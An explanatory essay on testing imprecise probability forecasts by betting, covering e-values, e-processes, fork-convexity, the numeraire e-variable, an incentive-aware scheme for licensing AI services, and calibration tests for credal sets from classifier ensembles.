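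She can also change the stake from run to run, as long as she chooses it before she sees the next outcome. She might estimate the chance of a drop from the runs so far, buy tickets as if the estimate were true when it exceeds 0.20, and buy none otherwise. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas use a running estimate that starts with half an event in one trial, so after 30 drops in 100 runs it is 30.5/101, or about 0.30. Before the first run it is 0.5, which would be a rash basis for a bet, so a cautious tester would start lower.

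The model could also be wrong in the other direction, and the Sceptic can bet that the chance of a drop is below 0.10 by selling tickets. If she sells a little over half a ticket for each unit of capital, a drop halves her capital and a safe run adds about 5.6 per cent. She could sell up to about 1.1 tickets per unit and still be able to pay out. Against a robot that never drops anything, selling that many would multiply her capital by 20 in 29 runs, but a single drop would take all of it.

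A tester who doesn't know which end of the interval is wrong can split her capital, using half to buy tickets and half to sell them. If one half shrinks to nothing, the other has to grow by a factor of 40 to bring the total to 20. At a steady 30 per cent of drops, that takes about 131 runs instead of 107. If she has a reason to choose a side, it is better to bet on one side at a time, because buying a ticket at 0.20 and selling one at 0.10 on the same run loses her 0.10, the width of the interval, whatever the outcome. Against the vacuous forecast she would have to buy at 1 and sell at 0, so she could never gain.

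The same game works when a run can end in more than two ways. In *Computable randomness is about more than probabilities* (Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020), the Sceptic may take any bet whose upper expectation over the credal set is at most zero. So she can buy any quantity that depends on the outcome at its upper expectation or sell it at its lower expectation. In the model with parcels on time, late or dropped, the expected profit per run was between 0.2 and 5.4. If the robot actually loses 0.5 per run on average, she can sell the profit at 0.2 and gain 0.7 per run on average. Bets on such quantities can also distinguish between credal sets that give every event the same lower and upper probabilities.

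### Errors that no longer cancel

The always-wrong weather forecaster, who gave rain 0 to 0.1 on days that were all wet and 0.9 to 1 on days that were all dry, passed Höltgen's count test but does badly against a Sceptic. When the forecast is 0 to 0.1, the Sceptic buys one rain ticket at 0.1 for each unit of her capital. It rains, so she gains 0.9 per ticket and her capital grows by a factor of 1.9. When the forecast is 0.9 to 1, she sells one ticket at 0.9 for each unit of her capital. It stays dry, so she keeps the 0.9 and her capital again grows by a factor of 1.9. Starting with 1, the Sceptic has 13.0 after four days and 24.8 after five, so she rejects the forecasts on the fifth day.

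She doesn't have to know beforehand that the forecaster is always wrong, since she would make the same bets if she only suspected that the forecasts were too extreme. If she were mistaken and it rained on only 5 per cent of the days with a forecast of 0 to 0.1, she would lose an average of 5 per cent of her capital on each of those days.

For a less extreme example, suppose that 50 heavy and 50 light parcels all have the forecast 0.10 to 0.20, and that 15 of the heavy ones and none of the light ones fall. The total of 15 is in the middle of the allowed range. A Sceptic who suspects that weight matters spends an eighth of her capital on tickets before each heavy parcel, and before each light one she sells the half ticket or so per unit described above. The heavy parcels multiply her capital by 4.1 and the light ones by 14.9. Neither would be enough alone, but together they multiply it by 61.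 If she tested each group separately, she would have to correct for running two tests, but she needs no correction here because all her bets go through one account. She does have to see each parcel's weight before its run, and she can't add bets afterwards.

If she has ten such theories, she can bet a tenth of her capital on each. If only one is correct, the bets based on it have to multiply their share by 200 without gains from the others. At the growth rate for a robot that drops 30 per cent of its parcels, splitting the capital this way adds about 82 runs to the wait.

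This game can't detect a chance that changes over time but stays within the interval. The robot that dropped 50 parcels in its first 500 runs and 100 in its next 500 was hard to reconcile with one fixed chance, but its rate stayed between 0.10 and 0.20, so the Sceptic has nothing to gain on average at those prices. The game therefore tests the moving reading of the interval. To refute the fixed reading, the tester needs a separate Sceptic for every value from 0.10 to 0.20, each trading at that price, and she can reject only when all of their capitals have reached 20. The smallest of these capitals is an e-process, a measure of evidence that remains valid whenever the tester stops. Here, Sceptics who knew to switch from selling to buying halfway through would each end with more than 20,000.

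### Upper probability as a price

So far the interval has described one run at a time, but the game also gives probabilities for events that span many runs. *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) explains that Shafer and Vovk define the game-theoretic upper expectation of a payoff as the smallest amount of money the Sceptic would need at the start to be sure of covering that payoff, whatever outcomes Reality chooses. If the payoff is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, this amount is the event's upper probability.

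When the forecast for each of the robot's next two runs is 0.10 to 0.20, the upper probability that it drops exactly one parcel is 0.34. This is the smallest amount the Sceptic can start with and still secure a payoff of 1 if exactly one parcel falls. She can find it by working backwards from the second run. If the first parcel has fallen, she needs the second to arrive, and with 0.90 she can secure a payoff of 1 in that case by selling one ticket at 0.10. If the first parcel has arrived, she needs the second to fall, and one ticket costs her 0.20. So after the first run she must have 0.90 if the parcel fell and 0.20 if it arrived. Starting with 0.34, she achieves this by spending 0.14 on 0.7 of a ticket for the first run.

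If both runs had the same chance of a drop, the probability of exactly one drop would be at most 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32. The extra 0.02 comes from the moving reading, in which the second chance may depend on the first outcome. An adversary would pick 0.20 for the first run, then 0.10 if the parcel fell and 0.20 if it did not, which gives 0.34.

The adversary's best probability agrees with the Sceptic's price in general. De Cooman and colleagues note that, for all the usual events and payoffs, the game gives tight bounds on the probabilities and expectations under every sequence of single-number forecasts that stays inside the intervals. If the intervals shrink to single numbers, the game gives the ordinary probabilities. *A Particular Upper Expectation as Global Belief Model* (T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) derives the same upper expectations without betting, as the most cautious extension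 of the one-run forecasts that satisfies a short list of axioms.

Ville's inequality is almost trivial in these terms. Suppose a strategy turns 1 into at least 20 whenever a certain event happens. If the Sceptic starts with 0.05 instead and scales down all her bets in proportion, she ends up with at least 1 whenever the event happens, so the event's upper probability is at most 0.05. The argument uses only prices and outcomes, so someone who shares Höltgen's distrust of true distributions can still use the test. For them, a rejection means that an event occurred which the Forecaster himself had priced at 5 per cent or less.

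### Sequences that are random for an interval

De Cooman and De Bock use the game to define randomness. They call an infinite sequence of outcomes random for a forecast if no *allowable* strategy lets the Sceptic's capital grow without limit along it. In one standard version, a strategy is allowable if some computer program can calculate its bets. The definition needs such a restriction because, for any sequence, some strategy happens to bet on the right outcome every time. There are far more strategies than programs, so most of these lucky strategies cannot be carried out by any program.

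Defining randomness by bets can rule out sequences that a definition based on frequencies accepts. Persiau and colleagues recount Ville's objection that a sequence can pass von Mises's test of selected subsequences while its running frequency approaches the limit only from below. In a truly random sequence, the running frequency should keep crossing the limit. A betting strategy can exploit regularities like this one-sided approach, even though all the tested frequencies converge to the right values.

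De Cooman and De Bock prove that a Forecaster who believes his own intervals must be almost certain that the sequence will be random for them. Their proof splits the Sceptic's capital as the tester did above. The allowable strategies can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so she can give each a positive share of her capital, such as half to the first and a quarter to the second. If any strategy's capital grows without limit, so does her total, and by Ville's reasoning the upper probability of that is zero. The theorem concerns the Forecaster's consistency, not his accuracy, so even the always-wrong weather forecaster, if she believes her forecasts, must be almost certain that nobody will get infinitely rich by betting against them.

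Constant intervals arise naturally when chances change from run to run. Suppose the robot has a 0.10 chance of a drop on odd-numbered runs and 0.20 on even-numbered ones. If a model always forecasts 0.15, a Sceptic can sell tickets on the odd runs and buy them on the even ones, and she will typically have 20 after about 300 runs. The only constant forecasts that survive such betting are intervals that contain both 0.10 and 0.20. *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* (2017) had already reported that the smallest constant interval for a sequence may be wider than a point, and that in some cases there is no smallest one. De Cooman and De Bock describe using a constant interval as trading some precision for a simpler model.

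The imprecision in the example is avoidable, since anyone who notices the pattern can alternate between forecasts of 0.10 and 0.20. But De Cooman and De Bock proved that imprecision can't always be avoided this way, since some sequences are random for an interval but not for any more precise computable forecast.

The changing, uncomputable forecast that Persiau and colleagues match to each constant interval can't be made by drawing the chances at random with probabilities that a program could compute, because the program could then average over them and produce a precise forecast of its own. For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed before each run to choose between a 0.10 and a 0.20 chance of a drop. To anybody who can't see the coin, the chance is 0.15 every time, and the outcomes would almost certainly be random for that single number.

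### From infinite sequences to finite records

These theorems imply that if a sequence is not random for a forecast, somebody could have refuted the forecast after finitely many runs, because some program's capital grows without limit and so must pass 20. But the theorems don't identify the program or limit how long it takes. De Cooman and colleagues show that, for one of the standard definitions of randomness, there is a single universal strategy whose capital grows without limit whenever that of any other allowable strategy does. In general, though, a program can only approximate the capital of such a strategy from below, with no way to tell how close the approximation is. In practice, a tester has to pick a few strategies and can learn only whether those succeed.

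The converse is false. Suppose the robot drops its first thousand parcels and then produces a sequence that is random for the interval from 0.10 to 0.20. The whole sequence is still random for that interval, because the definition depends on whether the Sceptic's capital grows for ever, and a thousand runs can multiply it only by a finite amount. A Sceptic who bets an eighth of her capital on each run would have rejected the model after the eighth drop, when she had 25.6. The early rejection is more useful to a company deciding whether to keep using the robot.

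A finite record also cannot show that an interval is the most precise forecast a program could give. Any finite list of numbers is computable, since a program can store it. After 1,000 runs, someone could write a table with a 1 for every run that ended in a drop and a 0 for every other run. The table fits the record perfectly and is as precise as a forecast can be, but it contains no forecast for run 1,001. To compete with the interval, a more precise forecaster has to announce each number before the run, while a Sceptic can still bet against it.

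## Testing general sets of distributions with e-values, and an AI licence built on them

The parcel bets used a simple kind of set, in which the chance of a drop on each run lay between two prices. Other models give sets that can't be described by such prices. One set might contain only a handful of distributions, and another might contain only those with the same unknown chance of a drop on every run. Statisticians can test sets of any shape with e-values. Like the Sceptic's capital, an e-value is unlikely to become large if the model is right, but it doesn't require a market in tickets.

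An e-value is a non-negative number that a tester calculates from the data by a rule chosen beforehand. The rule, called an e-variable, must have an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution in the set. A large e-value is evidence against the whole set. As with the Sceptic's capital, a tester who rejects the set when the e-value reaches 20 will reject a valid set at most 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians have used such rules since at least 1970, as Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf note in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (2024), but the main research groups agreed on the name only in 2020.

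E-values from successive batches of data can be multiplied. If one warehouse reports 5 and a second, using new parcels, reports 4, the combined e-value is 20. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, point out that multiplying remains valid even if the second warehouse ran its test only because the first result looked promising. They also warn that a small e-value, like a Sceptic's low capital, is not necessarily evidence *for* the set.

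An e-process is a running version of an e-value, which the tester recalculates after each observation. Its expected value is at most 1 whenever she stops, as long as her decision to stop depends only on the data she has seen. A list of e-values, one for each sample size, doesn't automatically have this property, because she could wait for an unusually large one.

### Many games at once

For a single distribution, a Sceptic's capital is an e-process. The test of a fixed drop chance used a separate Sceptic for every value in the interval and counted only the smallest capital. Chugg and colleagues extend this approach to any set of distributions, with one game against each distribution on the same data.

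Suppose the data come from some member P of the set. The Sceptic who plays against P can't expect to gain, and the poorest Sceptic has no more than she does. The reported wealth therefore can't be expected to exceed the starting stake. This holds whichever member is true, so the tester doesn't need to know which one it is. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) formalises the same idea by requiring that, for every distribution in the set, an e-process stay at or below some test supermartingale for that distribution. The supermartingale can be different for each distribution.

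A set may contain infinitely many distributions, so the tester needs a shortcut to find the poorest Sceptic. Universal inference, a method from Larry Wasserman and colleagues, provides one. The tester chooses an alternative to the set, and every Sceptic bets as if it were true. Each Sceptic's capital is then a likelihood ratio, the probability that the alternative gave to the data divided by the probability that her own distribution gave to them. The numerator is the same for every Sceptic, so the poorest is the one whose distribution gave the data the highest probability. To find her capital, the tester only has to divide the alternative's likelihood by the largest likelihood in the set.

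For the robot whose drop rate doubled halfway through, the fixed chance of a drop that best fits the data is 0.15. The alternative puts the chance at 0.10 in the first half and 0.20 in the second. Dividing its likelihood by the likelihood at 0.15 gives the poorest Sceptic's capital, about 21,300, in one step.

The tester can't look at the data and then choose the alternative that fits it best. With a single toss of a fair coin, the best-fitting alternative gives probability 1 to whatever happened, so the ratio is always 2, and so is its expected value. But she can forecast each outcome from the earlier ones and multiply the probabilities she gave to the outcomes that occurred. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, stress that she can use any forecasting method, however complicated, because a bad one weakens the test but never makes it invalid.

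Even a file-compression program can supply the numerator. Chugg and colleagues describe a test by Ryabko and Monarev, who ran the output of standard random number generators through programs like zip. If the program shortens a string of supposedly fair coin tosses by 20 bits, the e-value against fairness is 2²⁰, or about a million. This is strong evidence that the bits aren't random, but it doesn't show that zip's implicit probabilities describe how the generator works.

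Universal inference can also refute a claim that seems to allow any data. Ramdas and colleagues test whether a coin has *some* fixed chance of heads, anywhere from 0 to 1. This claim can be refuted because the chance is fixed; if it could change between tosses, the claim would be the vacuous forecast, which no data could refute. Suppose a tester suspects that the robot drops every second parcel, and the first five runs go safe, drop, safe, drop, safe. Her alternative gave this pattern probability 1. The best-fitting fixed chance of a drop is 0.4, which gives the pattern probability 0.4² × 0.6³, or about 0.035. The e-value is the ratio of these two probabilities, about 29, so she can reject every fixed chance after five runs.

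When the tester has no particular pattern in mind, Ramdas and colleagues average over all the ways in which the chance of an outcome might depend on the previous one. If there is such a dependence, the e-process typically grows exponentially. But it shrinks towards zero if a robot alternates between two safe runs and two drops. This pattern is as regular as the first one, but the previous run alone doesn't help predict the next, because half of all drops follow a drop and half follow a safe run.

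### Two coins

The difference between one Sceptic and many is clearest with a very small set. Suppose a model allows only two possible chances of heads for a coin, 0.1 and 0.9, but the coin is actually fair.

First consider a single Sceptic who bets one toss at a time. Her bet multiplies her capital by some number *a* after heads and some number *b* after tails. To be a valid bet against the set, it must not favour her under either coin:

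- under the first coin, 0.1*a* + 0.9*b* ≤ 1
- under the second coin, 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* ≤ 1

Adding these conditions and halving the result gives 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* ≤ 1, so the bet doesn't favour her under a fair coin either. The same is true of every bet she can make on any toss, so her expected capital never grows.

Now two Sceptics play, one against each coin, and both bet that the coin is fair. For the one playing against the 0.1 coin, heads multiplies her capital by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and tails multiplies it by 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. For the other, the factors are swapped. One head and one tail together multiply each Sceptic's capital by 25/9. After three heads and three tails, both have about 21, which is enough to reject at the threshold of 20. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, both have (25/9)⁵⁰, or about 10²².

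These two Sceptics get past the obstacle because each makes bets that would be unfair against the other's coin. If the first toss is heads, the poorer Sceptic has 5/9. Under the 0.1 coin, the next toss will probably be tails, which would leave both with 25/9. The smaller of their two capitals is therefore expected to rise after that first toss, which no single Sceptic's capital may do under a distribution in the set. But its expected value at the start of the game is still at most 1, whenever the tester stops.

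The enormous e-value refutes the claim that one of the two coins was used throughout, but not the claim that somebody picked one of them afresh before each toss. If each pick is random, with equal chances, every toss has a 0.5 chance of heads, and the results are indistinguishable from those of a fair coin. Ramdas and colleagues make the same distinction with chances of 0.3 and 0.7. A long sequence has about 30 or 70 per cent heads if the coin is chosen once at the start, and about 50 per cent if it is chosen again before each toss.

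The same distinction separated the fixed and moving readings of the model that allows the robot only a 0.10 or 0.20 chance of a drop. On the fixed reading, if drops occur at a steady rate of 15 per cent, testing the model against an alternative of 0.15 produces an e-value of 20 after about 360 runs.

### Forks

Ramdas and colleagues explain the two-coin result with a concept called fork-convexity. A fork combines two distributions over whole sequences of outcomes. It follows one for a while and then, depending on the outcomes so far, continues with it, switches to the other, or chooses between them at random. A set is fork-convex if it contains every distribution that can be produced by forking two of its members. A fork before the first toss is an ordinary mixture, so every fork-convex set is convex. The converse is false, because an ordinary mixture doesn't allow later switches.

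They prove that if a Sceptic's capital is a test supermartingale for a set, it is also one for everything that repeated forks can reach from that set, because a bet that is unfavourable under both branches of a fork is unfavourable whichever branch comes next. Forks can reach the fair coin from the two coins, and every distribution over sequences of heads and tails from the set of all fixed chances. So a single Sceptic whose capital must be a test supermartingale for all the fixed chances can never raise it above 1, even against the robot that drops every second parcel.

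If a set is already fork-convex, a single Sceptic can do as well as many. Ramdas and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, some test supermartingale does at least as well as any given e-process. They note that fork-convexity is similar to rectangularity, the condition under which Grünwald and Halpern found conditioning to be sharply calibrated. The moving reading of the parcel interval is fork-convex, since it allows any chance from 0.10 to 0.20 after any history. A tester should therefore settle which reading she is testing before she chooses between one Sceptic and many.

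The obstacle also depends on how often the Sceptic settles her bets. For example, she can bet on *pairs* of tosses against the two coins. A bet that multiplies her capital by 25/9 when the tosses differ and by about 0.61 when they match is fair under both coins. If the tosses actually come from a fair coin, half of the pairs differ, and her capital typically reaches 20 after about 23 tosses. However, she can now stop only after complete pairs, and she refutes only the claim that each pair came from a single coin. Her result doesn't rule out that somebody switched between the two coins within pairs.

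### The fastest-growing e-value

A set usually has many e-values, and a tester wants one that grows quickly if the set is wrong. Once she has chosen an alternative Q, she usually maximises the e-value's expected logarithm under Q, since this determines how fast her capital grows in the long run. Larsson and colleagues prove that a best e-value, which they call the *numeraire*, exists for any set and any Q. If the data come from Q, the ratio of any other e-value to the numeraire has an expected value of at most 1.

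The numeraire is also a likelihood ratio. It is the likelihood under Q divided by the likelihood under a distribution P*, the *reverse information projection* of Q. In ordinary cases, P* is the distribution closest to Q among the members of the set, their mixtures and the limits of those mixtures. Closeness is measured by relative entropy, the average log-likelihood ratio between Q and the other distribution when Q is true. For the parcel interval and an alternative of 0.30, the closest chance is 0.20. The numeraire is then 1.5 after a drop and 0.875 after a safe run, the same as the Sceptic got by spending an eighth of her capital on tickets.

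With the two coins, a single toss and a fair alternative, P* is an equal mixture of the coins, which is itself a fair coin. The numeraire is therefore always 1, and the tester does best by not betting. Universal inference does worse, since it divides 0.5 by 0.9 whichever way the coin lands and returns 0.56. Larsson and colleagues use the numeraire to show that universal inference is inadmissible, meaning that a tester can replace it with an e-value that is never smaller and sometimes larger. Over 100 tosses, the numeraire divides by the average of the two coins' likelihoods, while universal inference divides by the larger one. With 50 heads the two likelihoods are equal, so both methods give the same e-value, but with a lopsided count the numeraire is nearly twice as large as the universal inference e-value.

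This improvement holds only if the tester fixes the number of tosses in advance. Suppose she stops after one toss if it is heads, and otherwise tosses once more. If the coin has a 0.9 chance of heads, the numeraire's expected value when she stops is about 1.16, which is above the limit of 1 for an e-process. Universal inference gives about 0.75. It loses some evidence by dividing by the largest likelihood, but it remains valid when the tester decides as she goes whether to stop.

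Fast long-run growth may also be the wrong aim. Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, point out that the usual justification for it is asymptotic, whereas a company may need to know about a faulty robot by the end of the month. They assign a reward to each possible rejection time and choose the bets that maximise the expected reward. This gives the classical most powerful test for a fixed sample when there is a hard deadline, and the growth-optimal bet when the reward decays slowly.

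### A licence as a bet on one's own compliance

So far, the person who produces the data has had no stake in the result. In AI regulation, however, a company profits from approval and knows more about its system than the regulator does. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values and credal sets to work out when a regulator can ensure that only compliant companies want to enter a market.

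Their regulator can test a service from outside but can't inspect its weights or training data. The regulator decides which distributions of test results are unacceptable, and these form the non-compliant set. The company has the burden of proof and wants the evidence to reject this set, unlike the sets in the earlier tests, which contained what a modeller believes.

Each provider pays an entry fee C and chooses a licence from a menu. A licence sets how much the provider may earn, from 0 up to a market cap R, based on its test results. The menu has to meet two conditions. *Obedience* means that a non-compliant provider can't expect to earn more than its fee from any licence. *Feasibility* means that every compliant provider can expect to earn more than its fee from at least one licence. If both conditions hold, and providers decide whether to enter based on expected profit, the compliant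 ones enter and the others stay away. Singh and colleagues call this the perfect market outcome.

For example, suppose the regulator forbids robots with a drop chance of 0.20 or more and charges a fee of 100. One licence pays 125 if the robot delivers its parcel in a test run and nothing if it drops it. The expected payout is 112.50 for a robot with a drop chance of 0.10, 100 for one with 0.20, and 87.50 for one with 0.30. Only the first payout exceeds the fee, so only that robot's developer has a reason to apply.

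The licence's payout divided by its fee is an e-value for the non-compliant set, because the expected value of this ratio is at most 1 under every forbidden distribution. Singh and colleagues show that the regulator can safely offer every licence with this property. A provider can therefore design its own licence, and the regulator only has to check that it isn't profitable on average under any forbidden distribution.

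The fee and the cap also limit how lenient an ordinary pass-or-fail test can be. If a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad systems, and a pass is worth 100 times the fee, a provider with a bad system expects to earn five times what it pays. To deter such providers, the regulator has to keep the error rate at or below C/R, which is 1 per cent here. But if the test is so strict that good systems rarely pass, providers with good systems will stay away too.

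When the requirement concerns an average, such as mean accuracy, a licence can work like the Sceptic's account. Its value starts at the fee, and the provider chooses how much to stake on each test result being better than the threshold. For more general requirements, Singh and colleagues propose a likelihood ratio between the distribution the provider declares and the closest forbidden one, capped at R/C. This proposal has a gap, because it defines "closest" relative to the provider's true distribution, which the regulator doesn't know. Measuring from the declared distribution seems to fix this, since the ratio is then the numeraire of Larsson and colleagues, and its expected value is at most 1 under every forbidden distribution.

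### Why the non-compliant distributions must form a credal set

Singh and colleagues' main theorem is that a menu with both properties exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a credal set, meaning a closed, convex set.

One direction follows because a licence's expected payout under a mixture of distributions is a weighted average of its expected payouts under each. If two forbidden distributions each give an expected payout of at most C, so does any mixture of the two. If the regulator counts that mixture as compliant, no licence can give it an expected payout above C without doing the same for at least one of the forbidden distributions. The forbidden set must also contain its boundary. If the regulator forbade only drop probabilities above 0.20, a robot at exactly 0.20 would be compliant, but no licence could give it an expected payout above C without doing the same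 for some robots just above 0.20.

Conversely, suppose the forbidden distributions form a closed convex set. For each compliant distribution, a standard theorem of geometry guarantees a payout with a higher expected value under that distribution than under any forbidden one. The regulator can shift and shrink this payout until it lies between 0 and R and its highest expected value under any forbidden distribution is exactly C. The menu consists of one such payout for each compliant distribution.

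Many natural rules fail the condition. Suppose a rule requires a drop chance below 20 per cent for heavy parcels and for light ones. Robot A drops 30 per cent of heavy parcels and no light ones, and robot B does the reverse, so both are forbidden. But a provider that picks A or B with equal probability for each run drops 15 per cent of each kind, which complies. The same problem affects checklists that require a system to pass every item, and measures such as accuracy on the worst-served group.

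Singh and colleagues regard such randomising as a way round the rule, since the provider hasn't improved either model. That is debatable, because each customer faces a chance of 0.15, which the rule permits. Either way, the regulator has a problem, since any licence that attracts a provider using the random mixture must also attract one using only A or only B.

They suggest two solutions, each with a drawback. The regulator can forbid all the mixtures too. In the parcel example, with equal numbers of heavy and light parcels, only robots whose two drop chances add up to less than 0.20 would then qualify, so one that drops 12 per cent of each kind would be excluded. Or the regulator can replace the worst-group rule with a weighted average over the groups. With equal weights, robot A has an average of 0.15 and gets a licence, even though it drops 30 per cent of heavy parcels, which the original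 rule was meant to prevent.

### The experiments

In the first of three experiments, Singh and colleagues banned three distributions over three outcomes: (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). A strategic provider sampled from them at random, which made all three outcomes equally likely. A naive regulator, who divided the likelihood of this mixture by the largest likelihood among the three, granted the licence, but a regulator who tested against the whole credal set refused it.

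This repeats the two-coin example. The naive regulator correctly refuted the claim that the provider used one banned distribution throughout, but the provider chose again each time which banned distribution to use. The evidence builds up slowly because the distributions are so similar. If the three outcomes occur equally often, the ratio takes more than 1,150 observations to reach 20.

The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training data, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear over water, so a model can do well by using the background instead of the bird. The non-compliant provider's model was trained in the ordinary way, and the compliant provider's was trained to do well on its worst group of images. The fee was 15 and the cap 250. After a burn-in of 300 samples, the compliant provider's licence grew to the cap, while the other provider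 never earned back its fee. The difference came from the hard images, such as waterbirds on land. The two licences were worth about the same on the easy images.

The non-compliant set here consisted of the ordinary model's predictions mixed in varying proportions with random guesses. The experiment therefore shows that the licence excludes a model the regulator already has. A new model that relied on the background in a different way might fall outside this narrow set, and the regulator would then count it as compliant.

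The third experiment tested a fairness rule, which required the rates of positive predictions for two groups to differ by less than 0.6. This rule isn't convex, because two models with large gaps in opposite directions can average out to no gap. Singh and colleagues therefore based the licence on how often two people, one from each group, receive different predictions. This frequency is never smaller than the gap, so the licence still keeps out every non-compliant provider, but it can also keep out compliant ones. Providers with a gap of 0.45 took part, while those with a gap of 0.5 stayed out although they met the rule. Their simulated rates were 0.1 and 0.6, so the two predictions differ 58 per cent of the time, which leaves a provider very little to gain. The exact cut-off is uncertain because the main text and the appendix list different simulated gaps.

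### Where the incentives could fail

The guarantees work only through providers' expected earnings, and a licence doesn't physically stop anyone from deploying a system. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real providers may be averse to risk or less than fully rational. In the parcel example, a robot with a drop chance of 0.19 is compliant, and its provider has an expected profit of 1.25 on the fee of 100 but a 19 per cent chance of losing the whole fee, so a cautious company would stay away. With a drop chance of 0.21, the provider has an expected loss of 1.25 but still makes a profit of 25 in 79 per cent of cases, which might tempt a company willing to gamble. More test runs would separate good robots from bad ones more reliably, but robots close to the threshold would remain hard to tell apart.

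The providers must also know their own systems. A company that sincerely believes its robot drops 10 per cent of parcels, when the real figure is 30, will buy the licence. It will lose money on average, but its customers will have broken parcels in the meantime. The company must also have little to gain outside the licence. If being in the market brings it more than 12.50 in publicity or useful data, it is worth entering the robot that drops 30 per cent of its parcels.

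The theory also assumes that test results resemble what happens in use. Singh and colleagues note that a provider can pass a narrow test with a harmful system, for example by gaming the test or overfitting to benchmarks. Their model has only one provider, so it doesn't cover companies that coordinate. It also takes the non-compliant set as given. If the regulator defines that set badly, the market may sort providers as described in the theorem while the licence gives weak standards undeserved legitimacy. Having to prove compliance may also make it more expensive to enter the market, and so strengthen the large companies that can most easily afford it.

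## Testing sets of classifiers against labelled data

The e-values of Singh and colleagues needed a set written out explicitly, such as a list of three banned distributions. In machine learning, credal sets more often come from a group of trained classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or the description of a parcel, and gives a probability for each label on a list. A group of classifiers gives a different credal set for every input, and the tester usually has only one observed label to compare with each set.

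### From an ensemble to a credal set

An ensemble is a group of classifiers for the same task. To make a *deep ensemble*, engineers train the same neural network several times from different random starting weights. *Dropout* uses only one network and switches off a random part of it for each prediction, so repeated predictions for the same input will differ.

Suppose three classifiers give the chances that a parcel will be on time, late or dropped as (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The credal set contains every weighted average of these three lists, so it puts the chance of a drop between 0.10 and 0.20. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that many credal sets in machine learning come from ensembles in this way. If a set has a curved boundary, a modeller can first enclose it in a slightly larger set with finitely many corners.

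The set widens as the classifiers disagree more, but training doesn't guarantee that the true probability lies between their predictions. Ten networks trained on the same flawed photographs may agree closely and all be wrong.

### Calibration for a whole set

For a single classifier, Jürgens and colleagues use the strictest common form of calibration, which groups inputs by their whole list of predicted probabilities and checks the probability of every label in each group. Weaker definitions require checking only the most probable label, or each label separately.

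Mortier and colleagues extended these definitions to sets by requiring that some weighted average of the classifiers be calibrated, with the same weights for every input. Jürgens and colleagues let the weights depend on the input. Suppose, for example, that the robot drops 30 per cent of heavy parcels and 5 per cent of light ones. Classifier A gives heavy parcels a 0.30 chance of a drop and light ones 0.20, while classifier B gives them 0.10 and 0.05. The true chance is in the set for both kinds of parcel. With fixed weights, the forecast for heavy parcels is right only if all the weight is on A, but then the forecast for light parcels is 0.20 instead of 0.05. No fixed weights give both kinds the same forecast either, so the errors can't cancel. The set is therefore uncalibrated under the earlier definition, even though it is valid. Weights that depend on the input can select A for heavy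 parcels and B for light ones, which makes every forecast right.

Under the newer definition, every valid set is calibrated. If a set is valid, the true distribution for each input is a weighted average of the classifiers' predictions. Choosing those weights for each input makes the combined forecast equal the true distribution. Among inputs with the same forecast, the labels then occur with the forecast probabilities, so the combined forecast is calibrated.

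The converse fails because there are usually many calibrated forecasts. Jürgens and colleagues cite a result by Vaicenavicius and colleagues that one can group the inputs by any feature, forecast the label frequencies within each group, and be calibrated. If the feature is unrelated to the label, the forecast for every input is the overall frequency of each label. A set that contains this forecast is calibrated even if it excludes the true probabilities for every input, as the interval from 0.10 to 0.20 did for heavy and light parcels. In another example from Jürgens and colleagues, one classifier is always certain of the first label and the other is always certain of the second. Their weighted averages include every possible forecast, so this ensemble is vacuous and would pass the test on any data.

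### The 2025 test, step by step

The test by Jürgens and colleagues looks for the best combination of the classifiers and then checks whether it is calibrated:

1. Divide the labelled data into three parts. Train the ensemble on the first part.
2. On the second part, train another neural network to choose the weights. It takes an input and returns one weight for each classifier, with no weight negative and a total of 1.
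3. On the third part, use these weights to combine the classifiers' predictions, and measure the calibration error of the result.
4. Draw a random sample of the inputs in the third part, with repetition. Give each one an artificial label, drawn from the combined forecast itself, and measure the calibration error again. Repeat this 100 times.
5. Reject the set if the real calibration error is larger than 95 per cent of the artificial ones.

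The weight network in step 2 learns by minimising a proper score plus a small multiple of the calibration error (0.01 times the error in the experiments). A proper score is a penalty that is smallest on average for a forecaster who states the true probabilities. Minimising the calibration error alone wouldn't work well, because many forecasts are calibrated without being accurate. Adding the proper score favours combinations that are also accurate.

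The calibration error in step 3 is the typical distance between the forecast f(X) and the label frequencies among inputs with that forecast. In one version, it is the square root of the mean of ‖f(X) − P(Y | f(X))‖². Two inputs rarely have the same forecast, so the tester estimates the frequencies from inputs with similar forecasts, giving more weight to those whose forecasts are closest. Another version replaces the squared distance with relative entropy.

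Even a perfectly calibrated forecast has some measured error in a finite sample, and step 4 shows how much to expect. Suppose the combined forecast gives a 0.15 chance of a drop on each of 400 runs, and the robot drops 80 parcels. The observed frequency is 0.20, an error of 0.05. If the computer repeatedly simulates 400 runs with a 0.15 chance of a drop on each, the frequency of drops will be within about 0.035 of 0.15 in 95 per cent of the simulations. The observed error is larger than that, so the tester rejects the hypothesis that the combined forecast is calibrated.

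The p-value is the share of artificial errors that are at least as large as the real one. With 100 repetitions, it is a multiple of 0.01.

### Flaws in the earlier test

Besides using fixed weights, the test by Mortier and colleagues had two statistical problems. It chose the weights that gave the lowest calibration error on the same data it then used to decide whether to reject, so the weights could fit chance patterns in that sample. The artificial errors were not minimized in this way, because the test measured the error of the forecast that had produced the artificial labels. The real error therefore tended to be too small relative to the artificial errors, and the test rejected too rarely. Learning the weights on separate data removes this bias.

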